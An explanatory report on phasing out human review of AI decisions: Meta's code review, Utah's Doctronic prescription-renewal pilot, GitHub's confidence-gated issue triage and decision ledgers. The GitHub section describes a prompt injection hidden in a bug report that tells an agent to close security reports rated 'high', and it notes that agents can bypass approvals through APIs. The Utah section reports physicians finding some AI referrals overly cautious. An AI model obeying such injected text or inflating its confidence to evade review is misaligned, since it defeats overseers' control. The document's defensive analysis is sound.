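Meta also reports that the median time diffs spent waiting for and undergoing review fell by 35%. Review is only part of the time to close. Even if it took up all 10 hours, a 35% cut would save 3.5 hours, while the reported reduction is at least 7 hours. Medians don't add up exactly, but the gap suggests that RADAR's diffs also closed sooner for other reasons. They may have been simpler and needed fewer corrections, in which case part of the apparent time saving also comes from selection.

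Faster approval lets more code through, so total incidents can rise even if each diff is safer. The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%*, which draws on Reuters reporting, gives figures from internal posts at Meta. Changes to internal platforms and infrastructure rose by 220% in a year, while major technical and security incidents rose by 40% and the time spent on them rose by 70%. If all the incidents came from those changes, the rate per change would have fallen by 56%.

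These figures cover far more than RADAR, and they don't link the extra incidents to diffs that skipped review. Meta declined to comment on them. They are still a reason to limit the total number of incidents per week as well as the rate per diff, because total incidents can rise even as the rate falls if the volume of code grows faster.

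## How Utah plans to phase out physician approval of prescription renewals

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each set their own conditions for removing human approval. In Utah, a contract between the state and Doctronic sets the conditions. Doctronic is a telehealth company whose AI system questions patients online and decides whether to renew their existing prescriptions. For now, a physician approves every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. Under the contract, physicians will later review renewals after they are sent, and then only spot-check them.

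### What the system may renew, and which laws stood in the way

The contract is the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Despite its title, all parties signed it in October 2025. It lets the system renew 192 listed drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed provider has already prescribed them. The list includes contraceptives and drugs for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The system may not start a new treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, such as an opioid.

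Suppose a patient is running out of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. She proves her identity and uploads a photo of the pill bottle. The system checks the name and dose, then queries Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records from pharmacies. She then answers questions about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and any laboratory tests she should have had. If her answers fit clinical guidelines, the system recommends a renewal.

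The system must refer the case to a physician if Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, other information conflicts, or the case is complex or outside the guidelines. The patient can ask for a physician at any point. The pharmacist, who can see that the renewal came from an AI system, can also send it to a Doctronic physician. The agreement mentions "predetermined safety thresholds" for automatic referral but doesn't specify them.

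Normally, only a licensed prescriber can renew a prescription, as Mello explains in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*. Utah therefore agreed not to enforce its rules on unlicensed practice and parts of its telehealth law against these AI renewals. It also exempted clinicians from some conduct rules if their only role is to be the named prescriber. Patients can still sue if the system harms them. Federal law doesn't technically allow AI prescribing either, but the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

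### Three phases and no pass marks

| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Two press accounts of these numbers differ from the signed agreement. The agreement requires 250 patients in total and doesn't divide them by medication class, but Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, which summarises reporting by Politico, says physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class. That would mean 2,250 prescriptions across the nine classes on the drug list. The agreement also requires physicians to review every decision in phase two, while Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief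 program* describes that phase as a 10% sample.

The patient counts are the only numerical conditions for moving to the next phase. The agreement also names three benchmarks for phase one: the share of requests the system approves, how often physicians agree with it, and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy. It sets no minimum for any of them, so as written, the system could agree with physicians 60% of the time and still advance after 250 patients. Only physician agreement has much to do with safety, because a system can raise its approval rate by approving dangerous renewals.

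The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) has since described a stricter condition, requiring "consistent safety" in phase one before phase two can begin. This gives officials a reason to hold the system back after 250 patients, but they must decide what counts as consistent.

They also use their judgement to decide whether to demote the system. The state can cancel the agreement at any time and for any reason, which would stop automatic renewals altogether. The agreement doesn't set an error rate that would trigger cancellation or a return from phase two to phase one.

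### What 250 patients can establish

A serious error here is a recommendation to renew that could badly harm the patient if followed. If the system makes no serious errors in 250 cases, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/250, or 1.2%, on the serious error rate. At that rate, 12 of the 1,000 patients in phase two would get such a renewal before a physician reviewed it. If the system made no serious errors in either phase, the bound would fall to 0.24%. Lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 cases without a serious error.

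These counts must include dangerous recommendations that a physician stopped, since in phase two the physician would see them only after the prescription went out. That delay matters little for many drugs. If a physician notices the next day that a patient on a cholesterol drug is overdue for a blood test, the patient can still have the test. A later review helps less if the patient has just started another medicine that makes the renewed drug dangerous. The agreement sets no deadline for reviews in phase two, though the Division of Professional Licensing says they must happen soon after the prescription goes out.

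Phase three removes most reviews entirely, so it needs much stronger evidence. Suppose a review takes 90 seconds of a physician's time, which costs $5 at $200 an hour. If review catches half of all serious errors and each error costs $50,000, it costs more than it saves when fewer than one renewal in 5,000 contains a serious error. Showing that the rate is this low would take 15,000 renewals without a serious error, 12 times as many as the first two phases provide.

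Physicians would find rare errors slowly through the monthly sample in phase three. If the system made 1,000 renewals a month, including one serious error, a 10% sample would include a serious error about once every 10 months, and a 5% sample about once every 20 months. Physicians could find more errors with the same effort if they sampled renewals of risky drugs more heavily.

Doctronic could have a financial incentive to review fewer renewals. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) found that the company's terms of service disclaimed malpractice liability and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. If a serious error cost the company only $200, the $5 review would save it money only if more than 5% of renewals contained serious errors. The office proposed removing the disclaimer and lifting the cap for these renewals,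 and later listed changes to the terms among its improvements to the pilot. According to Becker's Hospital Review, Doctronic also has malpractice insurance that covers the system.

### Why one count can't cover 192 drugs

A single total for all drugs can hide problems with a dangerous drug among many safe ones. Five of the 192 drugs prevent blood clots. If patients requested every drug equally often, only six or seven of the first 250 renewals would be for one of these five. Even if seven such renewals had no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be about 35%.

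Reviewing 250 prescriptions in each class would help, but Doctronic's list groups drugs by use rather than by risk. Flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, is in the same class as common cholesterol drugs, and prednisone, a steroid, is grouped with hay fever tablets. A class could easily reach 250 problem-free renewals with none of them for its most dangerous drug.

After members of Utah's medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns about particular drugs, the office proposed different safeguards for them in its May memorandum:

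| Drugs | Proposed safeguard |
|---|---|
| Flecainide and similar heart-rhythm drugs | Remove from the list |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which prevent clots | Ask about bleeding and other warning signs before every refill; physician visit at about 90 days, then twice a year; current laboratory results on file |
| Prednisone and methylprednisolone | No automatic renewal of short courses; for long-term prednisone, physician visit at 60 days, then every quarter |
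| Chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug | Blood test within 30 days of the first refill; physician visit at 90 days |

This is better than one count for everything because it puts human review where a wrong renewal would do the most damage. It also weakens one of the memorandum's arguments. The office said it decided against requiring access to patients' full medical records partly because the list already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the same memorandum requires laboratory results before patients can get several drugs on the list.

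Another reason the office did not require full records was that doing so could shut out some of the people the pilot might help most. By one estimate, 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. The office instead recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free telehealth appointment, and note the reason if they decline.

### The first five months

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the results Utah published in May 2026. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as laboratory results, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The system referred the other 28% of cases to a physician. Physicians thought 69%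 of these referrals were appropriate and 31% were overly cautious.

If those last two percentages apply to all the referrals, 1,000 requests would divide like this:

| System's decision | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renew | 655 | 65 | 720 |
| Refer to a physician | 193 | 87 | 280 |
| All requests | 848 | 152 | 1,000 |

Physicians agreed with about 85% of all the system's decisions, compared with 91% for renewals alone. But the system seems to distinguish between cases, because a program that recommended every renewal would have matched physicians in only 742 of 1,000 cases, or 74%. This assumes that physicians would have renewed the 87 prescriptions they thought the system was too cautious about.

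A second physician reviewed the cases where the first had wanted more information. In 97% of recommended renewals, at least one of the two thought renewal was appropriate. This procedure can only raise the agreement rate, because nobody gave a second opinion on the renewals the first physician approved. If two physicians independently reviewed every case and each approved 91%, both would approve only about 83%.

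Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small but doesn't give the number of cases, so the margin of error can't be calculated. If the results came from 250 requests, the 91% would be based on 180 recommendations and have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 86% to 94%.

Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could adjust the system to approve more renewals. The state said it was in no hurry to make the system less cautious. Any such change would make the earlier results weaker evidence about how the system performs, because it would approve some renewals that the old version would have referred to a physician. The agreement doesn't require Doctronic to restart the patient count after changing the system.

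### Agreement with a physician as a measure of safety

The physicians in phase one review a decision the system has already made. A physician who sees a recommendation to renew may not look as hard for a reason to refuse. The 91% may therefore overstate how often physicians would have reached the same decision on their own.

The reviewers also judge each renewal using information that the system gathered. If the patient forgets to mention a new diagnosis and the system doesn't ask the right question, the physician may agree with the system on a dangerous renewal because the diagnosis is missing from the information they both use. Surescripts might show a new medicine, but according to the May memorandum, it doesn't reliably show recent laboratory results, new kidney disease or a pregnancy.

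Doctronic could test for both problems. For a random sample of requests, physicians could decide whether to renew the prescription before seeing the system's recommendation. For a smaller sample, a physician could phone the patient, take a fresh history and check the full medical record. The phone calls would cost far more, but they could reveal mistakes that physicians can't find by reading the system's notes.

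The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that physicians agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other. This is a reasonable standard for consistency, since no system can agree with two physicians who disagree with each other, but it isn't enough for safety. Two physicians might disagree about whether an overdue blood test can wait a month, while the system might miss a dangerous drug interaction, and each would count as one disagreement.

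Grading disagreements by risk can separate these cases. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, says Doctronic analysed the disagreements using a published medical risk scale. The reported cases ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". Doctronic therefore graded its own system's mistakes, and its own physicians did the reviews. The grades also leave out any dangerous renewals that both the system and the physician approved, because those produced no disagreement to grade.

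At that point, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. An outside team had found possible weaknesses when users tried to manipulate the system, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

Before the pilot, Doctronic cited a much higher agreement rate. Its proposal to the state describes a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, co-written by the company's founders. The system's treatment plan aligned with the clinician's in 99.2% of visits, but the leading diagnosis matched in only 81%. The diagnoses therefore differed in 95 visits, and in at least 91 of those the treatment plans still counted as aligned. That can be correct, since different illnesses sometimes need the same treatment, but it makes the 99.2% weaker evidence of good clinical judgement.

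The drop from 99.2% to 91% shows why the system needed a separate test on renewals. It isn't evidence that the system got worse, because choosing a treatment in urgent care is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a drug.

### The medical board's call for suspension

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. It said it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It also objected to treating renewals as routine, because each one is a chance to adjust the dose, look for side effects and check that the drug still works. Without that assessment, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, made a similar argument to the state in May.

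The state refused the next day. It argued that the pilot already met the standard of care because a physician reviewed every renewal. It also said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and pointed out that the board's role is advisory. The first argument is a good answer for phase one, but the board's main objection applies much more strongly to phases two and three. The American College of Physicians urged the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals without independently validated evidence of safety.

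The two sides also disagree about what the pilot should be compared with. The board describes a careful reassessment at each renewal. In its May memorandum, the office says that covering clinicians often approve requests from a queue with little individual review. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill without a prescriber's approval, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed. The office concedes that a patient's history matters most in long-term illness, and that a pharmacist may know the patient.

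Better evidence would help settle this disagreement. The office acknowledges that national data on how carefully clinicians review renewals are limited, and neither side has given an error rate for ordinary renewals. A system with a 1% error rate could make patients safer if physicians wrongly renewed 2% of prescriptions, but if physicians wrongly renewed only 0.1%, it would make ten times as many errors as they do.

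A count of wrong renewals would miss some effects. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* notes that physicians use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for other checks, such as preventive care. Delayed renewals can also harm patients, who may run out of medicine. The state promised to track this at launch, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). Three months in, its policy office had only anecdotal evidence of benefits and had left most of those measurements for later phases.

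### Where the pilot stands in December 2026

The pilot was still in phase one in October, when Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported that a physician had to approve every recommended renewal. The state doesn't appear to have announced a move to phase two since then. Either fewer than 250 patients used the system in about ten months, or the state kept requiring physician approval after the pilot reached that number. The second explanation would be more reassuring, but it's impossible to tell which is correct without the number of patients.

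The agreement's first 12 months ended on 24 October 2026. It allows one extension of up to a year, but the state doesn't appear to have said whether it granted one. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reported on 4 November that Utah had kept the programme and dropped two drugs from its list.

The state has also formed a joint working group with the medical board and started an independent review of the pilot. The slides for the board describe part of this work as third-party validation of the reported data. This would be useful for checking whether Doctronic reported its numbers correctly, but outside clinicians would have to judge the cases themselves to find out whether its physicians missed dangerous renewals. The state doesn't appear to have published any results from the review.

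Utah changed some of these arrangements in newer pilots that it announced in October. In one, Nolla Health's system can prescribe eight acne creams and gels. A physician reviews the prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they are issued, and reviews those for the next 400 weekly, after they are issued. If the first 100 contain no errors, the error rate could still be as high as 3%, but a mistake with an acne cream usually causes redness or peeling, so less evidence may be enough. The medical board will choose a physician to oversee the reviews, which makes them more independent than Doctronic's were.

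August AI, like Doctronic, will renew prescriptions for long-term conditions. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) explains that prescribers will at first review its refills before they reach patients, and will review them after only in later phases. According to HealthDay, August AI needs written approval from regulators before it reduces human oversight, so reaching a set number of patients won't be enough.

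## How GitHub routes issue changes by the agent's confidence

Software teams use GitHub to store code and track issues, which are bug reports or feature requests. Teams sort new issues by labelling them, assigning them to developers and closing duplicates. Since July 2026, GitHub has let agents that do this work give a reason for each change and rate their confidence in it as high, medium or low. The rating helps determine whether the change takes effect at once or waits for a person. GitHub relies on the agent's own rating, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta use a separate model to judge what an agent proposes.

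### One suspected duplicate at four automation levels

Suppose a user reports that an app crashes when exporting a PDF. An agent finds an older issue with the same error message and proposes to close the new one as a duplicate, with medium confidence. What happens next depends on the repository's automation level. GitHub's *About rationale, confidence, and approvals for issues* describes four:

| Automation level | What GitHub applies at once | The closure, at medium confidence |
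|---|---|---|
| Full control | Nothing | Waits |
| Cautious (default) | High-confidence changes | Waits |
| Balanced | Routine, clear-cut changes | Unclear |
| Full automation | Everything, unless flagged as uncertain | Probably takes effect |

The Balanced level is hard to predict because GitHub defines it in words instead of ratings. The three ratings and four levels suggest that Balanced applies medium-confidence changes, but GitHub also says it holds anything ambiguous, which may well include a suspected duplicate. If Balanced does apply medium-confidence changes, and "uncertain" means low confidence, then Balanced and Full automation do the same thing. A team should test both levels with a few harmless changes before relying on either.

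If the closure is waiting for approval, it appears in a panel on the issue with the agent's reason and confidence rating. A person can accept or decline it, or accept all pending changes on the issue with one click, which makes it easy to approve changes without reading them.

A team can also use the prompt to tell the agent to suggest certain changes, and GitHub then holds them for approval even at high confidence. It is less clear whether a prompt can make GitHub apply low-confidence changes without approval. At launch, GitHub (2026) said that an automation told to apply changes directly would do so. By August, GitHub said in its documentation that changes below the threshold always wait for approval, regardless of the prompt.

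GitHub's *Managing rationale, confidence, and approvals for issues* explains that each repository has one level, which covers labels, fields, issue types, assignees and closures. In August, the feature was still in public preview and GitHub was gradually rolling out the setting. GitHub doesn't say how often high-confidence changes are right or what error rate should move a team to a stricter level, so the team has to decide when to return changes to human approval.

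### What a "high" rating has to mean

An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If such an agent gives 200 changes a confidence of 90%, about 180 of them are right. GitHub doesn't attach a percentage to "high" confidence, so a team has to choose one before it can check the agent's calibration.

Suppose a team wants "high" to mean 97% right. It checks 1,000 changes with this rating and finds 30 mistakes, which is exactly 97%. But the mistakes aren't spread evenly:

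| High-confidence changes | Number | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue closures | 100 | 25 | 25% |
| Labels and other changes | 900 | 5 | 0.6% |
| All | 1,000 | 30 | 3% |

The agent is well calibrated overall but badly overconfident about closing issues. A mistaken closure also does more damage than a wrong label, because it can hide a bug report, while a label takes seconds to fix.

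Suppose a review costs 50 cents and catches 90% of mistakes. If a wrong closure costs $50, reviewing a closure saves an average of $11.25 (0.25 × 0.9 × $50). If a wrong label costs $1, reviewing a label saves an average of half a cent. The team should review every closure and none of the labels, but no automation level does that. Cautious applies all 1,000 changes without review, and Full control makes people read 900 labels and other changes that contain 5 mistakes. The best available option is probably Cautious with a prompt that tells the agent to suggest closures.

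Such differences occur in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) tested how often four models recommended items missing from a catalogue. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 1.2% of the time for films and 50.6% of the time for toys. All four models were underconfident about films and overconfident about toys, so calibration depended more on the catalogue than on the model. *TianoForge* (2026) tested language models on 37 issue reports from a firmware project. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged no false duplicates, while invalid reports were the hardest to identify. The sample had only two known pairs of duplicates, so it can't establish that closing duplicates is safe.

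As well as being calibrated, the ratings have to separate right changes from wrong ones, which is called discrimination. An agent that gave every change in the example 97% confidence would be perfectly calibrated, but nobody could use its ratings to choose which changes to review.

If an agent rates nearly every change "high", Cautious becomes nearly automatic approval. Models tend to give ratings near the top of the scale. In *PRAIB* (2026), a study of AI-written peer reviews, most models used almost only 4 and 5 on a five-point confidence scale, while human reviewers used all five points. *Beveridge* (2026) found that general-purpose models gave between 23% and 67% of their answers the same maximum confidence. A threshold can't separate answers with the same rating, so a team has to automate all of them or none.

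### How well agents predict their own success

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 coding tasks, most of which required changes to several files. A second agent built on the same model then read each proposed solution and estimated the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success | Discrimination (AUROC) |
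|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen failure. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. With only 100 tasks, the margins of error for GPT and Claude both include 0.5, so their confidence scores may not have distinguished solutions that worked from those that failed.

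Across the three models, 72% of the failed solutions got a confidence estimate of at least 70%. A team that treated 70% as "high" would have accepted most of the failures automatically. When the researchers told the second agent to look for bugs before giving its estimate, the share fell to 45%.

The change of instructions may matter for GitHub because its agents must give a reason for each issue change along with the confidence rating. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) argues that an agent that has already committed to an action tends to justify it instead of criticising it. A team could ask the agent to list differences between two issues before it rates its confidence that they are duplicates. No one has published a test of whether this improves ratings on issues.

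In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to predict their success on 1,140 short Python tasks before trying them. Every model was overconfident, but most could tell likely successes from likely failures better than chance. On 499 longer tasks, the researchers asked ten models for a new estimate after every step. The Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked.

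These results probably exaggerate the problem for labels. A model that fails two thirds of its tasks can overestimate its success rate by up to about 67 percentage points, while one that gets 97% of labels right can overestimate its accuracy by at most 3. The models tested are also no longer current, but newer models can still be overconfident. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on multiple-choice questions with images, and all eight overestimated their accuracy on average. Claude Sonnet 5 did so by 10.1 percentage points, and the worst model by 59.6.

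Overconfidence is fairly easy to correct. If changes with a stated confidence of 90% turn out right 60% of the time, a team can read "90%" as "60%". Kaddour and colleagues nearly eliminated GPT's calibration error with this kind of adjustment. The adjustment can't improve discrimination, though, because it leaves the changes ranked in the same order of confidence.

Confidence scores need more information or training to better separate successes from failures. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trained agents on actual outcomes to predict whether they would eventually complete a task, and reports that even a weak agent's confidence became a reliable early signal. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) trained a small add-on that uses the model's internal state to estimate whether an answer is correct. It reached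 an AUROC of about 0.88, while the model's own stated scores performed close to chance and took only 8 distinct values across 10,705 answers. Most companies can't access the internal state of the commercial models they use, but a version that read only the question, its context and the answer still reached 0.80. All these results come from one small model, mostly on reading-comprehension questions.

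### Setting a threshold from labelled cases

A team can choose its threshold by checking past changes instead of picking the level whose name sounds right. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, gives a procedure:

1. Collect a sample of cases and judge whether each one is right or wrong.
2. Choose the highest acceptable error rate.
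3. For each possible threshold, calculate an upper bound on the error rate of the cases it would automate.
4. Use the lowest threshold whose bound is within the limit. If there isn't one, send everything to a person.

The bound comes from the Clopper-Pearson method, which works like the rule of three but also handles samples that contain errors. Testing several thresholds makes it more likely that one will look safe by luck, so Shen divides the permitted 5% chance of a mistaken bound among them.

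Suppose the team from the earlier example accepts an error rate of up to 2%, and also checks 200 medium-confidence changes other than closures, of which 16 are wrong. With two possible thresholds, each bound gets a 2.5% chance of being too low:

| Changes to automate | Checked | Wrong | Observed error rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels and others, high only | 900 | 5 | 0.6% | 1.3% |
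| Labels and others, high and medium | 1,100 | 21 | 1.9% | 2.9% |
| Closures, high only | 100 | 25 | 25% | 35% |

The team can automate high-confidence labels. Adding medium-confidence labels would keep the observed rate just under 2%, but the true rate could be as high as 2.9%, so the team should wait to automate those. Closures should go to a person.

Showing that a model meets a strict error limit takes many labelled cases. Shen tested 11 small models on two sets of questions, using 200 labelled cases for each set. Only 3 of the 22 combinations of model and question set qualified at a 20% error limit, and none qualified at 10%. One that failed to qualify at 10% was later wrong on only 8.1% of the test questions it answered. It may have been good enough, but 200 cases were too few to prove it, because 16 errors in 200 give an upper bound on the error rate of about 12%, even if only one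 threshold is tested.

The people who judge the cases should do so before seeing the agent's reason and rating, and they also need to check the old records. In the *TianoForge* study, people examined the reports that models had flagged and found two pairs of duplicates and three invalid reports that the original labels had missed. A team that trusted those labels would have counted the models' correct answers as mistakes.

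Once the threshold is in force, the approvals panel shows only the changes GitHub holds, so the team also needs to audit a sample of the changes that took effect automatically. Choi and colleagues show that such an audit can measure accuracy even if the confidence ratings are badly calibrated, as long as the sample within each confidence level is random. With 200 checked answers from GPT-5.5, the typical error in the accuracy estimate was 2.5 percentage points when they sampled each level in proportion to its size, and 4.6 when they took equal numbers from each.

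The team has to repeat the procedure after changing the model or prompt, because a case once rated "high" may now be rated "medium". In the peer-review study, different instructions moved nearly 27% of GPT-5's ratings from 4 to 3. New kinds of work can also make a threshold unreliable. *UniGuard* (2026) set a threshold intended to let a safety model decide at least 80% of cases itself, but on three unfamiliar benchmarks the uncalibrated model decided only 34% to 42%. That error sends too many cases to people, while the opposite error would let too many mistakes through. After any such change, a team can switch to Full control until it has checked enough new cases.

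### Why permissions still matter

GitHub calls these approvals "a workflow convenience, not a security control". An agent with permission to change issues can bypass the panel by making the change through GitHub's APIs.

The agent also chooses the rating. Suppose the PDF bug report contains hidden instructions to close every open security report and rate each closure "high". If the agent obeyed, its closures would be applied without approval at the Cautious level. Full control would hold them if the agent submitted them as rated changes, but the agent could still try to apply them directly. To prevent that, the team has to limit the agent's permissions.

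In June, GitHub (2026) opened a public preview of Agentic Workflows, which runs coding agents inside GitHub's automation service. By default, an agent can change an issue without rating its confidence. A team can require the rating, so that the workflow fails without one, but the rating may still be inaccurate.

GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a working draft from October, describes stronger limits for these workflows. The agent can read the repository but can't change it. It writes its requests to a file, and a separate job with write permission checks them before applying them. That job accepts only the types of change the team has listed, up to a maximum number of each. If the team lists labels but not closures, hidden instructions can cause wrong labels but can't close anything.

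A team that wants automatic closures can restrict them to the issue that started the run. The instructions in the PDF report could then get the agent to close that report, but not the security reports. A team could also use the workflows' preview mode, which simulates changes without making them, for a shadow run.

GitHub acknowledges that an agent working within these limits can still make inappropriate changes that look legitimate. Confidence ratings may help people find changes the agent made by mistake, but an attacker who controls the agent can make it rate every change "high".

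## How a decision ledger compares predicted with actual outcomes

To set a confidence threshold, a team needs to know how earlier actions turned out. An action log lists the commands that ran and what they returned, which is rarely enough to tell. A decision ledger also records the agent's proposal, the rule that applied, the predicted outcome and the verdict before the action runs. Someone adds the actual outcome later.

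Consider an agent that keeps a web shop's software libraries up to date. It proposes to install a new version of the payment library:

| Field | Entry | When written |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Update the payment library from 4.1 to 4.2 | Before |
| Rule | Small updates run automatically if the tests pass | Before |
| Prediction | 95% chance that nobody reverses the update within 30 days | Before |
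| Verdict | Approved automatically | Before |
| Action | Installed at 14:02, no errors | During |
| Outcome | Reversed on day 12 after failed payments | After |

An action log would contain only the installation at 14:02, and that entry would look the same if the update had been good. *The evidence.\* Family* (Msebenzi, 2026) specifies such a log, with signatures that make later tampering detectable. Each record contains the tool, its arguments, its result and the decision to allow it, but no prediction.

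Action logs also tend to leave out refusals, because a refused action produces nothing to log. *Signed Decision Records for Agent Authorization* (B, 2026) proposes that systems write a signed record of every decision, including denials, which few systems keep today.

### What the published designs store

A single Claude Code session appears to have written *Decision Ledger Specification* (2026), although it looks like the internal policy of Every, a company that publishes newsletters and makes software. According to *Every Inc*, a page on the same website, the session wrote it while acting as Every's chief executive, Dan Shipper. The session worked from 63 published articles, and *Article Source Material* adds that it answered all the interview questions itself. The specification lists Shipper and a colleague as reviewers, but that is weak evidence that either read it.

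There is no sign that anyone has used the ledger. *Decision Ledger* (2026) contains three entries, one with an editor's response time of 4 hours 12 minutes, but it describes all three as representative examples.

The specification has 11 required fields, including the action, the reason for it and the outcome, but none for a prediction. The outcome must be success, partial success, failure, pending or escalated. Nobody may change an entry once it is written, so a pending outcome stays pending unless someone adds a linked entry. The ledger normally records only a daily count of the actions that an agent may take with full autonomy, even though people check those actions least.

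The design flags an agent or decision type for review if its success rate falls from above 90% to below 80% within 30 days. Predictions would make that flag easier to interpret. If an agent's success rate fell to 78% on harder jobs and it had predicted about 78%, its predictions would still be accurate, and a routing rule could use them to send doubtful jobs to people. If it had predicted 95%, its confidence would be a poor basis for routing.

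The DDSE Foundation's *Decision Ledger Obligations*, part of a specification for software that runs agents, requires eight kinds of entry. These cover the plan, the progress of each task, the policy verdict with a fingerprint of the policy in force, and the result of checks against acceptance criteria. The criteria come from a "goal card" that sets out what the user wants, according to the DDSE Foundation's *Specification Overview (v0.5)*. The required entries can therefore show what was supposed to happen and whether it did. They don't show how likely success seemed beforehand, but a team could add a probability because the specification allows extra fields.

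Several other designs are Internet-Drafts, proposals submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. A draft expires within six months, and publication doesn't mean the task force endorses it. B wrote his draft as input for a proposed working group on auditing agents.

*Cedulon Decision Profile* (Dogru, 2026) defines a decision record with 13 fields, including fingerprints of the request, the policy and the exact content the agent may send. An auditor compares these records with a separate list of what was actually sent. If a messaging agent asks to send a reply, the policy refuses, and the reply appears in the sent messages anyway, the auditor reports an "effect against refusal". This comparison catches actions that bypassed the gate, but it can't show whether a permitted reply was a good idea, because it checks only whether the reply was sent as approved.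 Dogru hadn't tested the design on a live log.

*Outcome Binding for Authorized Actions and Independently Observed Effects* (Schrock, 2026) comes closest to a full ledger. Before an action runs, someone signs a list of measurable effects and names the kind of source that must confirm each one. In one example, a plant's controller must report that it has dispatched an instruction, and an independent meter must show at least 5 megawatts. Each comparison is labeled within bounds, divergent or incomparable. If the required evidence is missing, the result is indeterminate. Schrock has tested this only in simulation.

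| Design | Prediction before the action | Outcome afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| *Decision Ledger Specification* | None | One of five words |
| DDSE Foundation | Acceptance criteria | Result of checking the criteria |
| Msebenzi | None | What the tool returned |
| B | A statement of what is expected or permitted | How the commitment ended |
| Dogru | Fingerprint of the permitted content | Whether that content went out |
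| Schrock | Measurable effects | Signed observations of those effects |

None of these six requires a probability of success, so a team that wants to check an agent's calibration would have to add one. The record in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* doesn't require one either. It has fields for the gate's verdict, who could have overridden it, and whether anyone reversed the effect.

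### Scoring ten predictions

Once a ledger contains probabilities and outcomes, a team can score the predictions, usually with the Brier score. The team counts each success as 1 and each failure as 0, subtracts the predicted probability from the result, squares the difference, and averages the squares over all the actions. A score of 0 is perfect, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25.

Suppose the library agent gives ten updates a 95% chance of success each, and eight succeed. Its Brier score is

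(8 × 0.05² + 2 × 0.95²) ÷ 10 = 0.1825.

A forecast of 80% for every update would have scored

(8 × 0.20² + 2 × 0.80²) ÷ 10 = 0.16.

The difference of 0.0225 comes from overconfidence. It equals 0.15², the square of the gap between the 95% forecast and the 80% success rate. To score below 0.16, the agent has to give different updates different forecasts. If it had forecast a 90% chance of success for the eight updates that worked and 40% for the two that failed, it would have scored 0.04.

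Squaring the errors matters when outcomes are successes or failures, because scoring by unsquared error rewards exaggeration. Popoto, a small software library, stores a numeric prediction before an action and later calculates the error without squaring it, which is reasonable for predicting a quantity. In the example, however, the average unsquared error is 0.32 for a forecast of 80%, 0.23 for 95% and 0.20 for 100%, so an agent would get the best score by forecasting 100% every time.

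Ten updates are too few to prove that the agent is overconfident. If each had a 95% chance of success, two or more of the ten would fail about 9% of the time. Twenty failures in 100 would be much stronger evidence, because the expected number would be five.

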